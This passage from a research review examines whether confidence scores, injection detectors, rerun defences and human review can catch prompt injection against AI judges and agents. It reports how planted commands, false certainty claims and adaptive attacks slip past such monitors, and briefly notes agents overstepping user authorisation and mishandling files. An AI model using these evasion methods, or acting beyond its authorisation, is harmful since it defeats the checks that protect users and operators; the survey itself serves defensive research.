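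The protection also produces false alarms. Even before the confidence rule, JEV flagged 27% of harmless requests, compared with 9–17% for the five language models the team tested as judges. The confidence rule would also flag any harmless message that JEV passed with low confidence in the severity.

The team measured confidence only under this one attack, on a task where JEV was hard to fool. JEV did worse at detecting phishing. It flagged 62% of phishing emails without an attack, and text that falsely reported the results of earlier safety checks got up to 29% of those emails through. An alarm would have more to catch on that task, but the result for harmful requests doesn't show that it would catch it.

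Li, Huang and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could fill the review queue by adding a sentence to harmless requests. For three judges from the GLM family of language models, the share of harmless requests that they did not pass rose from 9–12% to 19–31%. The results for JEV and the two GPT judges changed no more than they would by chance.

### A fixed threshold of 0.8

Hu and colleagues tested JEV on a wider range of decisions, including sorting support requests, moderating content and checking the actions of AI agents. They wrote or adapted 862 questions and attacked them with twelve methods. They counted an attack only if JEV had been right before it and the correct answer stayed the same, and they used other language models to check the second condition. The attacks reversed 46.3% of JEV's correct decisions. When the team repeated the original questions, JEV was wrong 0.17%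 of the time.

Paraphrasing a sentence or reordering the options reversed fewer than 10% of decisions. Planted commands reversed up to 92%, and a flawed argument for the wrong answer that contained no command reversed 77%.

To test an alarm, the team took questions that JEV had answered correctly and confidently, and assumed that software would act on any answer with a confidence of at least 0.8. Without an attack, 99.4% of answers met this threshold and none of them was wrong. Under attack, 58.7% met it, and 23.5% of those were wrong, so 13.8% of attacked requests ended in a wrong action with no review.

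The alarm stopped many answers but missed at least a quarter of the wrong ones. Answers fell below the threshold on 41.3% of attacked requests, and the alarm missed wrong answers on another 13.8%. If all the answers below the threshold were wrong, the model answered 55.1% of attacked requests wrongly, and the alarm missed 25% of those wrong answers. The share it missed is larger if some of the answers below the threshold were right.

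The average of 13.8% includes many attacks that barely affect JEV. Among answers that stayed above the threshold, 98.1% and 95.7% were wrong against the two strongest kinds of planted command, and 81.6% were wrong against the flawed argument. In one support question, JEV chose the right answer with a confidence of 1.00. After the team added a flawed argument, JEV chose a wrong one with a confidence of 0.96 to 0.97.

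A stricter confidence threshold helped. At 0.99, software would act on 37.7% of the attacked answers, and 7.9% of those would be wrong, so about 3% of attacked requests would lead to a wrong action. But a person would have to handle the 62% of answers that fell below the threshold.

Hu and colleagues then tested open typed decision models on the same attacked questions. The table shows five of the models. The first column covers all the questions each model had answered correctly, and the other two cover only those it had also answered confidently.

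| Model | Decisions reversed | Attacked answers sent for review | Attacked requests ending in a wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 46.3% | 41.3% | 13.8% |
| Decider-4B | 51.0% | 21.5% | 33.3% |
| Open-Jev-9B | 45.5% | 27.8% | 20.6% |
| CLM | 34.5% | 22.4% | 6.3% |
| Kev-4B | 41.7% | 49.0% | 2.5% |

The attacks reversed a similar share of decisions on Kev-4B and Open-Jev-9B, but wrong actions were eight times as common on Open-Jev-9B. Kev-4B's confidence usually dropped when an attack misled it, while Open-Jev-9B's often did not. A confidence alarm that works for one model can therefore fail for another, even against the same attack texts.

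Training a model to be calibrated did not fix this. The team compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in an added stage of reinforcement learning for calibration. Attacked requests ended in a wrong action 21.9% of the time without that stage and 22.0% of the time with it.

### Why the results differ

Part of the apparent difference arises because the teams counted different things. The 51–70% that Yao and colleagues report for the plain note is a share of successful hijacks, while the 13.8% from Hu and colleagues is a share of all attacked requests, including those on which the attack failed. As a share of all attacked requests, the figures for the plain note are 14–40%, which is much closer to Hu and colleagues' result, although they averaged over strong and weak attacks.

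Confidence on clean inputs explains more, because an attack can cause a visible drop only if the model was confident to begin with. When Yao and colleagues moved to other tasks, low confidence detected hijacked answers with an AUROC of 0.81 to 1.00 on encyclopedia entries that were easy to classify. The AUROC was only 0.44 to 0.75 on Yahoo Answers questions, where the systems were right just 71–78% of the time without an attack. Many clean answers to these questions also had low confidence, so the hijacked ones did not stand out. In *One Word Opens the Gate*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026) found no drop in confidence over 1,410 reversed guardrail decisions, where the average distance of the probability from 0.5 was 0.149 before the attack and 0.151 after it. However, these guardrails were already weak, with accuracies of 36–72% when guessing would give 50%.

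The teams also set different thresholds. Suppose JEV had returned the probabilities from the sports example, with 0.80 for World. With four options, its confidence would be (4 × 0.80 − 1)/3, or about 0.73. An alarm set at 0.8 would send the article for review, but one set at 0.7 would not. The calibrated threshold of Yao and colleagues would also let it through. A higher threshold could have caught it, but would have sent more clean articles for review than they had allowed. Hu and colleagues could set a higher threshold because they applied it to questions that JEV had answered confidently before the attack, so their 99.4% doesn't show how many ordinary answers an alarm at 0.8 would send for review.

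No realistic threshold would have stopped most of the hijacks that included a claim of certainty. JEV's confidence on a four-option question would be 0.95 if the top probability were 0.96.

The attacker's aim matters as much as the threshold. Hu and colleagues searched for text that would make JEV choose a wrong answer, and usually stopped once that answer had a small lead. As with adversarial images, stopping near the boundary tends to leave confidence low, so 13.8% may understate what an attacker who aimed at the threshold could achieve. The sentence that Li, Huang and colleagues used was meant to make a request look less severe. It may have led JEV to give two levels of severity similar scores, which would lower its confidence even when the message passed. Only the attacks that Yao and colleagues designed to beat the alarm were meant to raise confidence directly, and they got past it almost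 every time.

Li, Huang and colleagues suggest that JEV resists attacks when there is a clear rule to check and is easier to fool when it must weigh several clues, as in phishing. This may explain why it did so well as a safety judge. But its resistance on safety questions also depends on the attack. Hu and colleagues tested a real gateway that uses JEV to block jailbreaks and rejects any message with a score of 2 or more. A known jailbreak scored 2.5. When the team added an argument they had developed against a different question, the score fell to about 1.8, and the gateway let the message through in all three trials. The gateway has no confidence alarm, so the test doesn't show whether one would have helped.

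The evidence on claims of certainty is strong but narrow, because it comes from English news articles with four possible topics and mostly from one prompt per system. Yao and colleagues did not test dedicated safety classifiers or agents. They also note that their attacks were handwritten or assembled from handwritten parts, so stronger optimisation methods might do even better. A useful next experiment would add a claim of certainty to harmful requests screened by a safety judge like JEV, with the threshold set on ordinary traffic. It would need far more than seven successful attacks to show how many the alarm misses.

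## Other signals of manipulation and what confidence is still good for

A monitor can check whether the model is unsure of its answer, whether the input contains an attack, whether the model has noticed the attack, and whether the attack is steering the output. Confidence measures only the first. Text that claims certainty can steer the output while raising confidence, but a monitor that looks for the attack or its influence might still catch it.

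Models ignore many injections, so an attack can be present without affecting what the model does. A model can also identify an attack and still go along with it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) describes an experiment by Dong and colleagues with the open model Qwen3-8B. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations flagged 634 steps where the model had just read an injection. In 47% of them, the model explicitly identified the risk but did nothing to defend against it.

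### Detecting the attacks that succeed

Gupta and Tembey compared five detectors that use a model's internal activity. They gave two open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B, 2,000 attacks each and 1,000 harmless inputs in the same format. An attack counted as successful only if the model's response materially followed the planted instruction, which happened 800 times on Qwen and 569 times on Gemma. The table gives each detector's AUROC for separating successful and failed attacks from the harmless inputs.

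| Detector | What it looks for | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | Attention moving away from the user's task | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Exposure probe | Signs that the model has just read an injection | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Role Confusion | Outside text that the model represents like a system prompt | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
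| J-lens | Attack-related concepts in the model's activations | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| PIShield | Differences between clean and injected prompts | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

PIShield and J-lens were better at detecting failed attacks than successful ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that both the model and the detector can easily recognise a blatant injection, so the model often rejects it. A subtler injection may leave a weaker sign of recognition and have more influence on the response. Attention Tracker measures something closer to influence, because a model has to draw on the injected text to follow it.

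An alarm needs to catch the attacks that succeed, but a test that pools successful and failed attacks can hide how well it does this. On Qwen, Attention Tracker and PIShield had the same overall AUROC, 0.79, because 40% of the attacks in the test succeeded. If only 5% had succeeded, and each detector's AUROCs for successful and failed attacks had stayed the same, PIShield's overall AUROC would have been 0.89 and Attention Tracker's 0.70. Engineers would then probably choose PIShield, although it is much worse at detecting the attacks that do harm. PIShield could still be useful for alerting an operator to attempted attacks.

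BASIS, another experiment that Gupta and Tembey cite, supports the distinction. A detector trained to recognise injections separated them perfectly from clean inputs, but its AUROC for predicting which injections would succeed was only 0.71. A detector trained to predict success reached 0.95.

The evidence for Attention Tracker comes from two fairly small models and one prompt format. Successful and failed attacks may also have differed in wording or length, which could explain some of Attention Tracker's advantage. Gupta and Tembey set no threshold, so the results don't show how many attacks an alarm would miss at a tolerable false alarm rate. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which most customers of commercial providers don't have.

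### Detectors that screen the input

A separate detector reads the input before the main model does and estimates the probability that it contains an attack. The detector doesn't perform the main task, so text that makes the main model confident in a wrong answer won't necessarily fool it.

Real traffic contains few injections, so a useful detector must have a very low false alarm rate. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) trained a detector that caught 65.3% of injections while raising false alarms on 0.1% of harmless inputs. The best earlier detector caught 9.4% at the same false alarm rate. If 10 of 10,000 inputs contained injections, the new detector would catch six or seven and raise about ten false alarms, so around 40% of its alarms would be real. Fewer than 1% of alarms were real in the earlier example of a confidence alarm with a 5% false alarm rate. But the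 PromptShield test left out attacks that use automated optimisation, and the detector's training data resembled the test data.

Detectors do much worse on attacks unlike those they were built to catch. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set thresholds for three released detectors, aiming for 1% false alarms on one collection of harmless prompts, and used the same thresholds on other collections. The detectors missed 1–14% of a set of jailbreaks similar to those they were built to catch. They missed 69–97% of injections inside documents that changed the form of the model's response without adding harmful content. Biswas found that the detectors responded mainly to harmful wording, so they could miss an injection with innocent wording.

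Biswas also reports that the detectors were at least 99% confident, on average, that the attacks they missed were harmless. This is largely a result of the thresholds, which were between 0.004 and 0.028. An attack counted as missed only if it scored below the threshold, so the detector had to be more than 97% confident that it was harmless. The detectors' scores for all attacks, missed or caught, are better evidence. The larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 gave the injections with innocent wording an average attack probability of about 0.003. A rule that sent only borderline scores for review would have missed nearly all of them.

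An ordinary calibration test can hide this problem too. On a set of 838 documents, 60 of which had scams or misinformation planted in them, the same detector had a calibration error of 0.062 overall and 0.907 on the attacks alone. Because so few documents contained attacks, the error on them adds no more than about 0.065 to the overall figure.

About two in five injections worked on two small open models, and those the detectors missed worked about as often as those they caught. A general language model acting as the detector failed for a different reason. Its threshold did not suit the new inputs, so it missed 80.5% of the injections with innocent wording, even though it ranked them well (AUROC 0.91).

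*From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sending doubtful verdicts to a reviewer can make up for a detector's weakness. It used JEV and two versions of Prompt Guard 2 as detectors and GPT-5.5 as the reviewer, on 47,611 inputs. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, the combined system had to send the reviewer at least 91.9% of all inputs.

Part of the reason is that 88% of the test inputs were attacks, a far higher share than in ordinary traffic. On its own, JEV missed 27,231 attacks, or 57% of all inputs. Even if JEV had been unsure about exactly these inputs, the reviewer would have had to see about 56% of all inputs. The reviewer actually had to see 92.6%, which suggests that JEV was fairly confident in many of its wrong verdicts.

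The reviewer was also a poor substitute for a careful person. Lan and colleagues had set it to miss as few attacks as possible, and it flagged 98.6% of harmless inputs in the data used to set it up. Sending it an input was therefore almost the same as blocking that input, and the combined systems blocked 41–46% of harmless inputs. Recalibrating Prompt Guard's scores changed its confidence but not its verdicts, so it still missed the same attacks.

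Filters that look for strange text can fail completely against fluent attacks. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested one such filter on jailbreaks that read like ordinary requests, and it detected none in 3,000 trials. A monitor that looked for signs of harm building up over a conversation gave no warning in 87.9% of successful jailbreaks.

### Running the task again without the attacker's commands

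If planted text is steering a model, removing the commands in that text should change what the model does. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's email, and one message contains a hidden command to forward a private document. Software can remove the commands from the messages and run the step again. The agent will still write a summary, but it should no longer forward the document. An action that disappears in the second run was probably prompted by the email rather than the user's request.

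*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison before each action an agent takes. It weakens the commands in outside text but tries to keep the facts, which the agent may need. It also gives the second run the same history as the first, so that the runs don't differ for unrelated reasons. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) hides the user's request instead. If the agent takes the same action without seeing that request, the action presumably came from the outside text.

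Deciding how much of the outside text to remove is hard. In one test with GPT-4.1-mini, a mild version of AttriGuard let the agent complete 76% of harmless tasks, but 12% of attacks succeeded. In the same test, the standard version stopped every attack and let the agent complete 71% of harmless tasks.

He and colleagues then gave an attacker full knowledge of AttriGuard and 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The attacker succeeded in four cases on Gemini 2.5 and six on Llama 3.3 70B. The same procedure succeeded against MELON in 50 of 61 cases on Gemini. These results are encouraging, but AttriGuard's designers ran the test, and outside attackers may find weaknesses they missed.

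AttriGuard doesn't try to stop attacks that change only what the agent writes, such as a biased review of a paper. It also doesn't cover cases where a user tells an agent to do everything on a to-do list that an attacker can edit. The first exclusion matters for many of the decisions that confidence alarms are supposed to protect. A model can't label a news article without reading it, so software would have to remove only the planted note, and finding that note is the original problem. The comparison works better when the user's request already determines what the model should do, or when the operator has a second source that the attacker couldn't edit.

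*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) looks for influence without a second run. The system finds the passages that received the most attention when the agent chose its action, then has another model judge them by written rules. On a standard set of agent tasks, this cut the rate of successful attacks from 22% to 1% or less, while the share of tasks completed fell from 73% to 71%. That model still reads the attacker's text, so an attacker could try to mislead it too.

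### Limiting what untrusted text can do

An operator can also assume some attacks will go undetected and limit the damage they can do. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes a system called CaMeL that does this by dividing the work between two models. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The other reads the outside text but can't use any tools. It can only fill in values the plan needs, such as a date or an address. Software records where each value came from and who may read it, and enforces rules about how the plan may use it. A planted command can therefore change a value but can't add a step to the plan.

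He and colleagues compared CaMeL with the two methods that rerun the task. These are their results for Llama 3.3 70B, with attack success averaged over four kinds of attack that did not adapt to the defence.

| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Successful attacks | Time per task | Input tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 15.5% | 14 seconds | 22,800 |
| MELON | 54% | 10.5% | 29 seconds | 41,800 |
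| AttriGuard | 54% | 0% | 41 seconds | 45,400 |
| CaMeL | 37% | 0% | 105 seconds | 89,700 |

CaMeL took more than seven times as long as an undefended agent and completed far fewer harmless tasks, partly because it has to plan before seeing what the outside text contains. *CapLite* (2026) describes a similar system with less overhead, designed for small models. None of 7,432 attacks succeeded against it, but it completed only about 29% of tasks under attack. Three less restrictive defences completed 35–41% and let between 214 and 676 attacks succeed. A system that only tracks private information can also have less overhead than CaMeL. The one in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) added 37% to the running time and $0.017 to the cost of each run.

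Strict separation still leaves some openings. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out that untrusted data can influence which branch of a plan runs. If the plan is to pay an invoice unless it is marked as paid, whoever writes the invoice can decide whether the agent pays. The software can also wrongly treat a value as trusted when that value depends on an untrusted condition. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, adds that CaMeL relies on a trusted request and correct security rules. Wang and colleagues give the example of an attacker who keeps an email's recipient unchanged but adds a phishing advertisement to the body.

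Separation would not correct a false label on a news article either. But the software would mark the label as coming from untrusted text, and could require another check before the label triggers anything important.

### Review based on stakes or source

A system can also choose cases for review by what an action could do and where its inputs came from. Software can usually establish both without asking the model, so planted text has little chance to change them. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies this idea to a whole session. An unsupervised agent may have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. An email assistant that reads messages from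 strangers, searches the user's inbox and sends replies has all three, however confident it is. The rule's disadvantage is that it calls for supervision even when every message is harmless.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a finer division by stakes. The coding agent can read files and edit those in the user's project without a check, because reading changes nothing and the user can undo the edits. Riskier actions go to a classifier, which receives the user's messages and the proposed action but not the outside text or the agent's explanations. The operator therefore gets a second opinion based on material that the attacker did not write. The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 harmless real actions and missed 17% of 52 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The second figure is uncertain because the sample is small, and it covers cases where the agent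 was overeager, not cases of prompt injection.

Human reviewers may catch fewer dangerous commands than a classifier does. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier caught 89%. The testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. However, Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers might have taken more care with their own code.

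Other evidence suggests that people become careless when they review requests often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited, so that each extra request makes the next one less likely to be read carefully.

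This greatly reduces the value of a confidence alarm with many false alarms. In the earlier example, an alarm flagged 40 of 100 manipulated cases along with 495 clean ones. If reviewers recognised manipulation as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, they would stop only about five of the 100 manipulated cases. Sending reviewers fewer, more informative requests might help. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of its requests to run a single action, but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

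### Attackers who know the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to each of twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although the original evaluations of most of these defences had found almost no successful attacks. The attacks evaded three of the four input detectors more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Another defence, MELON, failed 76% of the time against an attack that used no knowledge of it, and 95% of the time against one that did.

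People were better attackers than the automated methods. On a selected set of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a competition collectively succeeded in every scenario. The image detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke eight years earlier followed the same pattern, except that attacks on images are much easier to automate.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power and, in some cases, the detector's own confidence score, so the success rates don't estimate how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. The researchers still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. But testing a defence only against a fixed list of known attacks doesn't show that it can stop someone who studies it. This applies to the results for PromptShield and Attention Tracker, since neither was tested against an attacker who tried to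 evade it.

### Where low confidence still helps

Low confidence remains a good way to find ordinary mistakes and ambiguous requests, which are usually far more common than attacks. It can also stop some attackers who don't try to control it, if the model's confidence falls when it is misled. *JevBreak* (2026) tested seven decision systems with an alarm set at 0.85. On four of them, including two versions of JEV, attackers could get a wrong answer past the alarm for only 0.3–4.9% of the decisions that had been confident before the attack. The share was about 20% for Decider-4B and gpt-6-luna, and nearly 90% for GLiNER2.5.

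In the same experiment, attacks that failed to change the answer still caused a serious problem by pushing 66–91% of the confident decisions they targeted below a confidence of 0.85. Yao and colleagues had found that planted requests for a lower probability barely reduced confidence in a correct answer. Text supporting a different answer may be more effective, so overloading the reviewers could be easier than the result from Yao and colleagues suggests.

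Confidence can also show which decisions would be easy to steer. Wu and Lim (2026), in *Decision Hijacking*, tested JEV on 510 cases in which an agent had to choose its next action. Attacks rarely made it choose the attacker's action. Even when attackers could see the scores and adapt to them, they succeeded in only 3.5% of the final checks. Attacks tended to succeed where JEV's preferred action had only a small lead before the attack, or where the attacker controlled more of the text. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that measuring confidence before the model reads any untrusted text could be useful. If the model is already unsure, the operator has good reason not to let untrusted text determine the choice.

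Low confidence can therefore justify adding a review, but high confidence should not cancel a review that the stakes or the source would otherwise require. If a request to transfer money came from a document an outsider could have edited, a person should check it even when the model's confidence is 0.99.

### How to test a confidence alarm

A test should use the threshold that the operator will deploy. The operator can set it using clean inputs from the system's own traffic, at a false alarm rate the reviewers can handle, and then keep it fixed. The most important result is the share of successful attacks that the alarm misses at that threshold, not the AUROC.

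Some of the attacks used to test an alarm should contain text that presents the wrong answer as certain. One handwritten sentence of this kind defeated the alarms in the news experiment, so plain injections alone are an easy test. People who know how the alarm works should also have time to try to defeat it.

The test needs many attacks that succeed in changing the answer. If an alarm catches all *n* of them, the highest missed share that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is

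1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This is 35% for seven successful attacks, 5% for 59, and 1% for 299. The calculation holds only if the attacks are independent and resemble those the system will face, so 299 small variations on one attack would be much weaker evidence.

Testers also need to confirm that the attacks reached the model. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes a fault that removed 91% of attack texts before they reached the agent, although each one was still counted as an attempt. Another fault made the software report a success rate of 21.7% when the true rate was 1.2%, because it counted any use of the tool the attacker wanted as a success, even when the agent used it for something else. With such false successes in a test, the alarm may seem to miss attacks that never worked.

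Failed attacks belong in the results too, because each one that sets off the alarm takes up a reviewer's time. The operator can then mix some manipulated cases into the normal review queue, among the usual false alarms, and count how many the reviewers stop.
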